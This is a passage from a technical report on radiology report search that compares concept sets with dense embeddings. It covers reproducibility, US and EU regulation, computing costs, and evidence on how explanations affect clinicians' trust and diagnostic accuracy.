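Readable codes are more useful once the count has shown that there is a problem. The auditor can remove the normal findings from every set and count again. If the excess disappears, the templates were probably responsible. With embeddings, the auditor could delete the template sentences and embed the reports again, which is much the same test but takes more computing. The cause of scanner bias in an image search would be harder to find, because there is no sentence to delete.

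### What to record so that someone can repeat a search

An auditor who wants to repeat a search from six months ago needs the archive as it was then and the old version of every part of the system that affected the search. For concept sets, those parts are the extractor, the negation rules, the linker, the ontology release, the permitted semantic types, the synonym links and the preference weights. For embeddings, they are the model, its tokeniser (the program that splits text into pieces), any rule for cutting long reports short and the settings of the search index. Concept sets are easier to read, but they require keeping old versions of more parts.

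Researchers often don't record which UMLS release they used. Zeng and colleagues reviewed 25 studies that used the UMLS, mostly for answering medical questions. They found that 84% didn't state the release, and the other four each used a different one. Only 11 studies had published their code, and a reader could reconstruct every step from linking onwards in only six of those. Nützel and colleagues don't state a release in their description of the method either.

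The choice of UMLS release can greatly affect which concepts a system links to a text. Zeng and colleagues kept scispaCy's phrase detection unchanged and swapped only the UMLS release behind it. The average number of concepts per medical exam question rose from 57.7 with the first release of 2020 to 71.8 with the first release of 2021, then fell to 67.2 with the second release of 2022. Each later release changed the linked concepts in at least 99.4% of the questions.

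That percentage sounds worse than it is, because one changed code among seventy is enough to count. A search that uses only SNOMED CT may also be more stable than one that uses the whole UMLS. Still, two reports could score 0.75 one year and 0.68 the next even if nobody edited either one. If the hospital stores the codes and weights with each search result, an auditor can explain the old score without the old software, but would still need that software to test a correction. Storing old embeddings also preserves the old cosines, but the auditor would need the old model to test an edited report.

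### The US exemption for software that clinicians can check

US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, on condition that clinicians can check the basis of its recommendations. Congress created the exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets out its current reading, which isn't legally binding, in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The software must meet four criteria:

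1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

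A search that takes only radiologists' written reports as input can meet the first criterion, whether it compares codes or CXR-BERT embeddings, because the FDA counts those reports as medical information. Software that analyses the X-ray itself for a medical purpose remains a device, even if it ranks images by clearly named features.

The fourth criterion depends on what the clinician can see. The FDA recommends a plain-language description of the software's purpose, inputs, general method, underlying data and validation results. The software should also display relevant facts about the patient and flag missing data. These recommendations apply to complex and proprietary software too, and the FDA lists AI among the methods that a developer might describe, so embeddings are not ruled out.

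One of the FDA's examples resembles report search. The software reads a patient's records, including the latest mammography report, and lists options for follow-up. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites and clearly described its purpose and users. The software still fails the fourth criterion because clinicians can't tell which information it takes from the report, whether the training data resemble their own patients, or which key variables influenced the recommendations.

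A concept-set search could supply the inputs and key variables directly by showing the codes and weights behind each score. It would also need validation results, so a vendor using the method of Nützel and colleagues would have to measure the linker's accuracy. The screen would need careful design because the FDA warns against information overload, which a list of 56 codes could easily cause.

An embedding search has a weaker case because a cosine score alone doesn't identify the key variables, although a clinician can still read the retrieved reports and judge them independently. A vendor could add an attribution method or separate scores for side and size. It is unclear from the guidance whether a post hoc explanation is enough if it may not accurately reflect how the search ranked the reports.

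Neither design qualifies for the exemption if clinicians use it for urgent decisions, because the FDA assumes that they won't have time to check the basis for its results. It is also unclear how the FDA would classify a search for similar cases, since none of its examples is one. The nearest is exempt software that compares the daily steps of a patient with COPD with those of similar people in a database. Software outside the exemption is regulated as a medical device and may need FDA clearance before sale.

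### US rules on disclosing how a model was made

Separate rules cover software that developers supply with certified health-record systems. *Decision Support Interventions*, a guide from the federal health-IT office ASTP/ONC, explains that a developer who includes a predictive tool in a product certified for decision support must supply "source attributes" for it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists these attributes, including the tool's developer and funding, its intended and out-of-scope uses, its training and test data, and whether it uses demographic data. Users must be able to reach a plain-language description from the software.

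These rules may not last. In December 2025 the government published a proposed rule called HTI-5 (Federal Register, 2025). Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that it would remove the source attributes, partly because ASTP/ONC sees a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. The disclosure requirement was still in force in January 2026, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). The change would take effect with a final rule, according to ASTP/ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart*, so a developer needs to check whether one has been issued.

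Either design could meet this requirement, because source attributes describe a tool as a whole, not the reasons for a particular result. Vendors of concept-set software, too, would probably have to describe their training data, since the extractor and linker are trained networks. That description wouldn't help an auditor explain why the recovered patient came first.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its main duties on "high-risk" systems. An AI medical device is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* notes that this covers the vast majority of AI medical devices, including decision-support software. The Act has no counterpart to the FDA's first criterion, so taking only text as input doesn't exempt a system. The same report-search system could therefore be exempt from device regulation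 in the US but high-risk in the EU.

As of December 2026, the Act's high-risk duties don't yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. A system on the market by the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Hospitals with older search engines will need to know whether retraining an embedding model or replacing a linker counts as a significant change.

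The duties may also be reduced for medical devices. Osborne Clarke describes a separate European Commission proposal under which the high-risk requirements would no longer apply directly to these devices. The 2026 amendment made that kind of change only for machinery.

If the duties take effect as planned, high-risk systems will have to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, under the European Commission's *Article 12*. Both designs can do this. The Act doesn't require a medical search to log its codes, cosines or model version. The full text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* does require certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other features to log the database searched and the input that led to a match. A hospital would do well to log the same things, though that clause doesn't apply to it.

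The European Commission's *Article 13* requires a system to be transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where applicable, what information it can provide to help explain its output. When appropriate, they must also give its performance for particular groups of people. Measuring this requires counts across many patients, whether the system uses concept sets or dense embeddings. The European Commission's *Article 14* also requires that the people overseeing a system be able to interpret its output correctly, override it and stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much.

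Concept sets make it easier to satisfy these two articles, but neither article requires a system to be interpretable by design. Article 14 refers to "the interpretation tools and methods available", which could include post hoc explanations of embeddings. A regulator might still object to a tool that regularly gave users the wrong reason for a match.

Patients gain little from the Act's right to an explanation. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, people can ask about the role of an AI system in a decision that significantly affects them, but only if the system is high-risk under Annex III. The right doesn't cover a report search that is high-risk only because it is a medical device, whether it uses concept sets or embeddings. The 2026 amendment kept the article's start date of 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027.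 It's therefore doubtful whether anyone can use the right before then.

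## Computing cost and upkeep

Nützel and colleagues call text embeddings "computationally expensive" and present concept sets as an efficient alternative, but they publish no timings for either method. Other teams have timed most of the parts separately, which is enough for the rough estimates below. These are for the 227,827 studies in the Boston archive and assume one report per study and 28 entities per report, the average that Jain and colleagues found.

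### Processing each report once

An embedding model runs once per report, while the concept-set pipeline runs RadGraph-XL twice per report and SapBERT twice per entity. RadGraph-XL's extractor is itself a fine-tuned CXR-BERT, so the sets must take more compute to produce than CXR-BERT embeddings.

Prabhu and colleagues timed several models on one NVIDIA L40S graphics processor (GPU). QureRadEmbed embedded 226 reports a second, with reports truncated to 256 tokens. BGE-base, a small general-purpose model whose embeddings have 768 numbers, took 1.4 seconds for 2,000 reports. RadGraph F1 took 24.5 seconds for 2,000 reports. If extraction accounts for nearly all of that time, RadGraph F1's extractor handles about 82 reports a second. The extractor is slower than QureRadEmbed even though it has 0.11 billion parameters and QureRadEmbed has four billion, probably because it also has to classify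 stretches of text and the relations between them.

For the linking step, Remaki, Tannier and Gérardin (2026), in *LongBEL*, measured 575.5 mentions a second with a multilingual version of SapBERT on an H100, a faster GPU. Two lookups for each of 6.4 million entities would take 6.2 hours at that speed. Together with the storage figures explained below, this gives:

| | Concept sets | BGE-base | QureRadEmbed |
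|---|---|---|---|
| Processing the archive once | 7.7 hours (1.6 extracting, 6.2 linking) | under 3 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Storing the results | 64 MB | 700 MB | 1.2 GB |

The processing times come from different machines and texts, and Prabhu and colleagues don't specify which version of the RadGraph extractor they used, so the times could easily be wrong by a factor of two. QureRadEmbed would still be faster, because the concept sets take about 27 times as long.

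Storing the candidates for each phrase could save much of the linking time, because SapBERT ignores the surrounding sentence and always returns the same candidates for the same phrase. The 226,563 entities that radiologists marked for Delbrouck and colleagues included only 19,772 different combinations of words and label. If phrases repeat as often in the Boston reports, looking up each entity without its modifiers would take 16 minutes instead of three hours. The second lookup, which includes the modifiers, would save less time because longer phrases repeat less often.

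Hospitals without a GPU would wait longer for SapBERT, which took 8 to 13 times as long on an ordinary processor as on a GPU in the tests in *BERT might be Overkill* (2021). The paper also presents a much smaller linker that matched SapBERT's accuracy and ran faster on an ordinary processor than SapBERT did on a GPU.

Both methods cost little to run. Processing and embedding 70 million pages for *GovScape* (2025), a public search engine for US government documents, cost about $1,500 in computing, not counting storage fees. At that rate, 227,827 one-page reports would cost about $5. Even at $5 per GPU hour, the 7.7 hours for concept sets would cost less than $40. A hospital that wrote 500 new reports a day would need about a minute of daily GPU time to turn them into concept sets.

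### Storage

Concept sets take up less space than embeddings. With two lookups per entity, a report has at most 56 codes. Each code takes four bytes and its assertion status takes one, so a report needs at most 280 bytes. An embedding of 768 numbers at four bytes each needs 3,072 bytes, and QureRadEmbed's 2,560 numbers at two bytes each need 5,120. The sets are 11 to 18 times smaller, but an ordinary laptop could hold all three versions of the archive in memory.

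The set pipeline also needs a dense index, which holds SapBERT's embedding of every name in the vocabulary. The Spanish SNOMED CT lists that Remaki and colleagues used contain 546,814 names, more than twice as many as the Boston archive has reports. Their embeddings would take up 1.7 GB at 768 numbers per name. In Remaki and colleagues' speed test, which used other vocabularies, the stored names took up 20.1 GB. A hospital has to keep this index for as long as it adds reports or accepts free-text queries.

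Storing only a few features per passage saves space whether or not a medical ontology defines those features. Park and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to reduce 8.8 million web passages to about 23 learned features each, and the whole index took 0.57 GB. Ordinary embeddings of 768 numbers would have taken 27 GB. Search quality on their main test was 83% of the original dense model's. With about 65 features per passage, the index grew to 1.27 GB and quality rose to 90%.

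### Answering a query

Searching sets is fast with an inverted index, which lists the reports that contain each code. The program reads the lists for the query's codes, counts how often each report appears, and applies the set formula. It can skip reports that share no code with the query, because they score zero. But common codes have long lists. If most reports rule out a pneumothorax, the program has to score most of the archive for any query that includes "no pneumothorax".

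The simplest way to search embeddings is to compare the query with every report. For this archive, with 768 numbers per embedding, that takes about 175 million multiplications. The usual faster method is an HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world) index, which links each embedding to some of its near neighbours. The search follows these links towards the query, but it can miss a close match.

Lin (2024), in *Operational Advice for Dense and Sparse Retrievers*, tested these options with the same search software on a desktop computer. Two of the test collections are a little smaller and a little larger than the Boston archive:

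| Documents | Full scan, queries per second | HNSW, queries per second | Inverted index, queries per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 171,332 | 66 | 100 | 65 |
| 382,545 | 38 | 85 | 52 |

The computer ran 16 threads. If each handled one query at a time, a query took between 0.16 and 0.42 seconds, so users would hardly notice the difference between methods. The HNSW index did not measurably reduce search quality on these two collections, but Lin sees no compelling reason to use one for fewer than a million documents. Storing each number in one byte instead of four also had little effect on quality.

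Lin's inverted index held weighted words chosen by a neural network, and medical codes may behave differently. The gap was wider in a second benchmark, on 500,000 pages, where the *GovScape* team measured 750 queries a second for HNSW, 418 for an inverted index of ordinary words and 8 for a full scan. The HNSW search still found 99.98% of the true top ten results. Neither benchmark suggests that a fast embedding index would be slower than an inverted index at this scale.

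These timings exclude preparing the query. At the throughputs above, converting a new report would take about 0.12 seconds for a concept set and 0.004 seconds for a QureRadEmbed embedding, though a report processed alone would probably take longer than these batch averages. Someone building a cohort can avoid the delay by choosing codes from a menu. All this applies to exact matching; measures based on information content are much slower.

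### Comparing reports with a language model

The large differences in computing cost appear when a language model has to read both reports. Prabhu and colleagues timed 1,000 comparisons with each method on the same GPU. The table also gives each method's agreement with radiologists' error counts on the ReXVal report pairs:

| Method | Seconds per 1,000 pairs | Agreement with radiologists |
|---|---|---|
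| BGE-base embeddings | 1.4 | 0.378 |
| QureRadEmbed embeddings | 8.8 | 0.336 |
| RadGraph F1 | 24.5 | 0.399 |
| RaTEScore | 99.6 | 0.223 |
| GREEN | 2,755.1 | 0.445 |

GREEN agreed best with the radiologists but took 313 times as long as QureRadEmbed. More computing didn't always bring better agreement, since BGE-base beat QureRadEmbed here at a sixth of the cost. (On a second set of reports, QureRadEmbed was slightly ahead.)

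The ratio of 313 understates the difference for search because the embedding times include embedding both reports, whereas a search engine has already embedded the archive and only has to embed the query. GREEN has to process every pair from scratch. At 2.8 seconds per pair, comparing one query with the whole Boston archive would take more than seven days. Re-ranking the top 50 results of a faster search would take a little over two minutes, and the top ten about 28 seconds. Prabhu and colleagues note that better-optimised software could narrow the gap.

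RadSEM, Yang and colleagues' method for matching single statements with GPT-5, probably takes about as long as GREEN, but no timing has been published. It would also have to rewrite every report in the archive once, which would add another week of computing if each rewrite took as long as a GREEN comparison. Llama-EntScore takes 90 seconds per pair on an older graphics card, so it would need 15 minutes to re-rank ten results, longer than a radiologist would need to read the ten reports.

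### Annotation, licences and languages

Concept sets depend on a great deal of expert work. Radiologists marked 406,141 entities and relations in the RadGraph-XL reports, but Delbrouck and colleagues don't report how many hours this took. If two radiologists each spent five seconds on every annotation, they would have needed a combined total of about 1,130 hours, or 28 40-hour weeks.

Hospitals with English reports don't have to repeat this work, because Delbrouck and colleagues released their trained extractor. They also tested whether GPT-4 could do the extraction from ten examples, without such training. It reached an average F1 of 0.206 over the entity labels, compared with 0.797 for their model, mainly because it misunderstood the annotation scheme. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so a current language model might well be able to do part of the annotation.

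Other languages need their own extractors. Rabottini, Avenia and Angelella released one for Italian radiology reports in *RadGraph-IT* (2026). An English linker can also lose accuracy in other languages. In *Learning Domain-Specialised Representations for Cross-Lingual Biomedical Entity Linking* (2021), the English SapBERT ranked the right concept first for about 79% of English names, 47% of Spanish names and 23% of German names.

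Vocabularies with few names per concept may be part of the reason, because they give a linker fewer chances to match a report's wording. The English vocabulary that Remaki and colleagues used had 2.1 names per concept, and the Spanish one had 1.5. Even the multilingual SapBERT correctly linked only 45% to 50% of the symptoms, diseases and procedures in Spanish case reports. Remaki and colleagues' own linker, trained on annotated Spanish reports, reached 62% to 69%, but its larger version handled only 15.2 mentions a second. Linking each entity in the Boston archive once at that speed would take nearly five days.

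A hospital has to license the vocabulary and keep it up to date. The UMLS is free, but each user has to accept a licence. SNOMED CT has separate terms, and hospitals in countries outside SNOMED International may have to pay for it. When a new release changes the codes, the hospital should relink the whole archive, since linking only new reports to that release would leave the archive with codes from two releases. Relinking can reuse the entities already extracted, so it takes hours at most. Retraining SapBERT on a new release is optional and takes another 5 to 10 hours, based on the training times in *Learning Domain-Specialised Representations for Cross-Lingual Biomedical Entity Linking*.

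### Training data and retraining

Embeddings don't need an ontology or radiologists to mark entities, but training a specialised model takes many reports. Prabhu and colleagues trained on about five times as many chest X-ray reports as the Boston archive holds, and used eight H100 GPUs for the stages with long texts. They also used a language model to extract attributes from the training reports, and don't state how long the extraction or training took. A hospital can avoid this work by using an existing model unchanged, if that model handles negation and laterality well enough.

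Both designs use weights set by hand. Nützel and colleagues' formula has one for each of nine semantic types. RadSim has seven attribute weights, and the training recipe adds dataset weights and the margins by which some correct matches must outscore incorrect ones. Only a change to RadSim requires retraining, though not necessarily from scratch. QureRadEmbed's last training stage, which corrected its confusion of left and right, took 900 steps of 240 examples each.

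Re-embedding the Boston archive afterwards would take about 17 minutes, but someone has to check that the new version still finds the right cases. If a radiologist graded ten results for each of 100 test queries, at half a minute per result, the check would take more than eight hours. The same check would be sensible after a new ontology release or a change of linker.

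## What explanations do to clinicians' trust and decisions

Nützel and colleagues compared concept sets with embeddings, but no clinician used either search in their experiments, so their results can't show whether doctors who see a list of shared concepts trust the search more or make better decisions with it. Silva and colleagues came a little closer by having radiologists rank retrieved X-rays by relevance, but none used the search to make a diagnosis. The five clinicians who helped Bouchacourt and Brison judged only whether feature descriptions were accurate. The nearest evidence on decisions comes from tests of diagnostic AI that explains its answers, and from tests of image search tools, most of which don't explain their results.

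Researchers usually measure trust by asking clinicians to rate it on a scale, and accuracy by counting correct diagnoses. To measure appropriate reliance, they have to count separately how often clinicians follow correct advice and how often they follow wrong advice, so some of the advice has to be wrong. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024), the clinicians saw only correct advice, so anyone who accepted all of it without thinking would have had a perfect score.

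### Explanations in a dermatologist's vocabulary

The closest experiment to a test of concept lists comes from dermatology. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that distinguishes melanomas from nevi (moles) and explains its diagnoses in terms from a small ontology, such as "grey patterns" or "black dots or globules in the periphery of the lesion". Fourteen dermatologists marked these features on 3,611 images, and a neural network learned to recognise them. The system diagnoses a melanoma if it finds at least two melanoma features. The listed features therefore determine the diagnosis, much as the codes determine the score in a concept-set search. The system also outlines each feature on the image, but it derives these outlines from a post hoc heat map.

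The system's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on melanomas and on nevi, was 81%. An ordinary network without explanations reached 80%, so the readable design did not reduce accuracy here.

The team then recruited clinicians for a three-phase test between July and December 2022, and 116 finished it. All but one were dermatologists or dermatology residents. Each clinician first diagnosed 15 images without help, chose the ontology features that supported each diagnosis, and marked them on the image. At least two weeks later, they diagnosed the same images with the AI's diagnosis shown. After at least two more weeks, they diagnosed the images again with both the AI's diagnosis and its explanation.

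The AI's diagnosis alone raised the clinicians' average balanced accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%. Adding the explanation had these effects:

| | AI diagnosis only | AI diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Average confidence in own diagnosis (1–10) | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Average trust in the AI's diagnosis (1–10) | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Agreement with the AI | 77.1% | 79.5% |
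| Agreement with the AI when it was wrong | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The change in accuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.34). With explanations, 52 clinicians did better, 34 did worse and 30 did the same.

Confidence and trust did rise significantly. Chanda and colleagues reported increases of 12.25% and 17.52%, but both averages rose by only about a quarter of a point on the ten-point scales. These percentages are probably averages of the percentage change on each image, in which a rise from 1 to 2 counts as 100%. All participants saw the explanations last, on images they had already diagnosed twice, so some of the increase in confidence may have come from familiarity.

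The agreement figures suggest why accuracy hardly changed. With only two possible diagnoses, a clinician is right when they agree with correct advice or reject wrong advice. If the AI was right 81% of the time, the explanations must have raised agreement with correct advice from about 80.4% to 82.2%, which adds about 1.5 percentage points to accuracy (0.81 × 1.8). Agreement with wrong advice rose by 4.9 points, which subtracts about 0.9 points (0.19 × 4.9) and leaves a gain of roughly half a point. At these rates, explanations would lower accuracy if more than about 27% of the advice were wrong. The increase in agreement with wrong advice could be due to chance (p = 0.126), but the experiment gives no sign that explanations helped clinicians catch the AI's mistakes.

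Clinicians' trust didn't vary much with the AI's certainty either. Each explanation showed them whether the system had strong or weak evidence for a feature, and their trust averaged 6.95 when the evidence was strong and 6.96 when it was weak.

### Whether shared reasons produce trust

Chanda and colleagues tested whether clinicians trust a system more when it gives the reasons they would have given. They compared the features each clinician had chosen in the first phase with the features the AI listed, and measured the overlap with the Dice coefficient, which Nützel and colleagues also tried for search.

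When clinician and AI agreed on the diagnosis, the correlation between overlap and trust was only 0.087, so overlap accounted for under 1% of the variation in trust ranks. The correlation was 0.23 for melanomas and −0.10 for nevi. For nevi, the AI's most common explanation was "melanoma simulator", meaning a harmless mole that looks like a melanoma, because one of the annotating dermatologists had chosen it for most nevi. Many of the clinicians disagreed with this label. A concept list from radiology reports could lose credibility in the same way if it reproduced an annotator's habits.

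Clinicians also often disagree with each other about the reasons. The reasons two clinicians gave for the same lesion had an average overlap of 0.28, almost the same as the 0.27 between clinicians and the AI. A list of shared concepts can therefore be sensible and still differ from the list a particular radiologist would have written.

Experience made some difference. Clinicians who regularly took part in scientific discussions about dermoscopy (examining skin with a magnifying instrument) gained more from the explanations than from the AI's diagnosis alone. Those who rarely practised dermoscopy had the highest accuracy with the diagnosis alone and the largest drop once they saw explanations. Radiologists already know most of the terms in a chest X-ray report, which should help, but a hospital doctor from another specialty might find a list of those terms harder to use.

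### What the reviews count as success

Reviews of explainable AI generally find that explanations raise trust, though not reliably. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, found ten studies that measured the effect of explainable AI on clinicians' trust. Of the seven that used medical images, four reported a positive association between explanations and trust, one reached no clear conclusion, and two found little or no effect. All ten studies had at least a moderate risk of bias.

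Some of the positive results describe opinions more than behaviour. In one study, 295 physicians in Taiwan reported whether explanations made them trust an algorithm more and want to use it. In one of the studies that found little or no effect, Gaube and colleagues showed X-rays, with or without annotations as explanations, to 106 radiologists and 117 doctors from internal and emergency medicine. The annotations improved accuracy only among the non-radiologists and had no meaningful effect on either group's confidence.

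The review also covers a study of 41 practitioners who used recommendations about chemotherapy. They accepted recommendations more readily when explanations came with them, but the explanations didn't help them identify incorrect recommendations. In earlier interviews by the same team, some doctors and pharmacists skipped explanations, and others looked at them only to confirm what they already thought.

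Later reviews show a similar gap between clinicians' trust and their decisions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Of the 33 that measured trust directly, 24 found an improvement. Only six directly tested whether explanations protected clinicians from wrong advice. Two found that they did, two found that they made matters worse, one found no effect and one had mixed results.

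Ud Din and colleagues also count 23 of 34 studies as showing better decisions, but this count overstates what explanations add. One of the 23 studies tested 35 neurosurgeons, whose accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with an AI diagnosis alone, and 88.5% with the diagnosis and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not significant. When explanations led the neurosurgeons to change a decision, 31% of the changes were wrong.

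*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) reviews studies that compare AI with and without explanations. Explanations improved performance in five of 13 studies, had no effect in six and made it worse in two. Of ten studies on trust and similar attitudes, four found an increase, three a decrease and three no effect. In two of these studies, explanations of incorrect advice lowered trust. Raising average trust is a poor target for a search tool, because a good explanation should lower trust in bad results.

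Ud Din and colleagues found more promising results for explanations that use clinical concepts or similar cases than for heat maps. In the largest test of concepts, 46 clinicians at six hospitals judged explanations of ultrasound images useful in about three quarters of cases. These judgments are encouraging for concept lists, but they are again opinions. The strongest study of example-based explanations had 118 participants who were not medical experts. In a smaller study, 16 clinicians saw similar cases and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%.

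### Search tools in clinicians' hands

A few teams have directly tested searches for similar cases. *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (Cai, Reif and colleagues, 2019) describes work at Google on SMILY, a search tool for pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples. SMILY represents each image as a dense embedding of 128 numbers and returns the nearest images from past patients with their diagnoses. Pathologists can refine the search by cropping the image, choosing good examples from the results, or moving a slider for a named concept.

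To make a slider for "fused glands", for instance, pathologists label which images show fused glands. A simple classifier then finds the boundary between the embeddings of images with and without them. The direction V at right angles to that boundary points towards images with more fused glands. Moving the slider by an amount s changes the query embedding q to

q′ = q + sV

and the tool searches again from there. The underlying network stays the same. About 20 labelled images were enough to find a direction close to the one from all the labels. When pathologists compared results without knowing which had used the slider, they saw more of the chosen concept in the adjusted results in 99% of cases.

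Twelve pathologists then each diagnosed six difficult prostate images, three with SMILY and three with a plain ranked list of similar images. On a seven-point scale, they rated the usefulness of the images they found at 4.7 with SMILY and 3.7 with the plain list. Their trust in the system's capability was 6.0 with SMILY and 4.7 with the plain list, and all 12 preferred SMILY. Neither diagnostic accuracy (p = 0.55) nor confidence (p = 0.70) differed significantly. The study included only 72 diagnoses, so it could easily have missed a real difference in accuracy.

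The pathologists used the controls to find better images and also to investigate surprising results. Some removed part of the query image and searched again to see whether that part had caused the result, which let them test an unreadable embedding without any written explanation. But the pathologists also took a growing number of matches for their suspected diagnosis as evidence that they were right. This is risky because someone who keeps adjusting a search can usually get results that support their view. Cai and colleagues found no sign of worse decisions but warn about this confirmation bias.

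The pathologists using SMILY gained control over the search as well as a vocabulary for it, so the study doesn't show that concept lists alone raise trust. A concept-set search could offer similar control by letting users change the weights or delete a code from the query.

*Content-based image retrieval assists radiologists in diagnosing eye and orbital mass lesions* (Rumberger, Lim and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that retrieved cases improve diagnosis. In the study, 36 radiologists each used MRI scans to diagnose eight cases of tumours and other abnormalities in and around the eye, four with a similar-image search and four without. Most of the radiologists rarely saw such cases. All could use Google and reference sites such as Radiopaedia throughout. Accuracy was 63.2% without the search and 73.6% with it (p = 0.049), and the time per case was about the same.

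The search ranked cases by comparing dense embeddings of the images. Radiologists saw similar images with verified diagnoses but no list of reasons for the match, so a dense search can help clinicians without such a list. The study doesn't show whether adding reasons would help more.

The radiologists' confidence also came closer to their accuracy. Without the search, they were sufficiently or highly confident in 74% of their diagnoses and correct in 63%. With it, they were confident in 78% and correct in 74%. These are averages, so they don't show whether the confident diagnoses were the correct ones.

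Rumberger and colleagues also report a larger effect, from 55.9% when radiologists used only ordinary references to 70.6% when they used only the new search. This comparison is less fair because it leaves out the cases where radiologists without the search recognised the diagnosis and skipped references. They were right in about 80% of those cases, so the cases left for the ordinary references were harder. When the search was available, radiologists used it for nearly everything, including easy cases. The rise of about 10 points between the two halves of the experiment is the better estimate.

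With the search, accuracy rose for 21 of the 48 cases, stayed the same for 18 and fell for nine. Only three radiologists read each case in each condition. In three cases, two of the three were right without the search and none of the three with it. Differences like that can arise by chance, but they are also consistent with convincing wrong matches misleading the radiologists.

Studies of lung CT have been less conclusive. In *Impact of a content-based image retrieval system* (2022), eight radiologists read 108 scans, using a search tool for half of the readings. Reading time fell by 31.3% with the tool, while accuracy was 42.2% with it and 34.7% without it (p = 0.083).

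*Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists in high-resolution CT* (Böttcher, van Assen and colleagues, 2025) tested a commercial tool from Siemens with two radiology residents. On the same 14 patients, the residents' combined accuracy rose from 35.7% without the tool to 46.4% with it, or from ten correct diagnoses to 13. All of the improvement came from one resident, and both had seen the scans six weeks earlier. The abstract reports a larger increase, from 35.7% to 53.6%, but the second figure comes from a different set of patients. An expert radiologist rated the tool's results as relevant to the decision in 27 of 28 cases, while the residents did so in only 11 of 28 when they had to use it. Less experienced doctors may need more help to judge a retrieved case.

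### When the advice is wrong

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues that tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. They were given descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They assessed two patients without AI, three with a standard model and three with a deliberately biased model. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw image-based explanations of the AI's predictions.

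The clinicians' accuracy without AI was 73.0%. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, explanations reduced the harm to clinicians' accuracy by 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so a moderate benefit is still possible, but even a 7.2-point benefit would leave clinicians less accurate than they were without AI. Most of the harm remained even though the explanations visibly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

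Concept lists might do better because they name what matched and don't leave the reader to interpret a highlighted area, but two later results give reason for doubt. Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, in which heat maps, with or without numerical attributes, did not make the radiologists less likely to follow incorrect suggestions. *Proto-Caps* (2025) reports a small test of explanations that are closer to concept lists. Six radiologists diagnosed lung nodules with an AI's prediction alone, with scores for the nodule's attributes, or with those scores and example images. The explanations made the radiologists more accurate when the prediction was right and more likely to make a wrong diagnosis when it was wrong.

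The type of error may also matter. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026) reports interviews with radiologists about AI that assesses a cancer's stage, or how far it has spread. One type of explanation let them check individual lesions for mistakes, but not evaluate the reasoning behind the overall stage. Another type followed clinical reasoning and produced the strongest trust, but took more mental effort. A concept list resembles the first type because it can expose a wrong code but not a missing case.

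Some explanation designs have helped. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which showing ten clinicians evidence both for and against a diagnosis improved their accuracy and made their trust more appropriate. A search screen could similarly give the concepts that don't match as much space as those that do. The study was very small, but the change would take little work, since a concept-set search already computes both lists.

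### A trial that would settle the matter

Researchers could test whether concept lists help by randomising clinicians to three groups. All would diagnose the same chest X-rays using the same five past cases, shown in the same order. One group would see the matched and unmatched concepts for each case, another only a similarity score, and the third no explanation. Any difference between the groups would come from what the screen displayed, not from the quality of the search.

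Some of the past cases should be deliberately wrong. In some of these, the concept list should reveal the error, for example by listing "left" for the query and "right" for the result. In others, the list should be wrong, as when the extractor has marked a pneumothorax as present but the report describes it as resolved. Clinicians could catch the second kind of error only by reading the report. If people with concept lists opened fewer reports and missed more of these errors, the lists would be causing harm that a trust questionnaire could not detect.

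*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) describes a way to make faulty explanations for such a test. The researchers shuffled the contributions to the insulin dose among the patient features, and experts checked that none of the results matched a rare but plausible situation. The researchers didn't tell the doctors that the explanations were faulty. Researchers could swap concepts between reports in the same way in a search trial.

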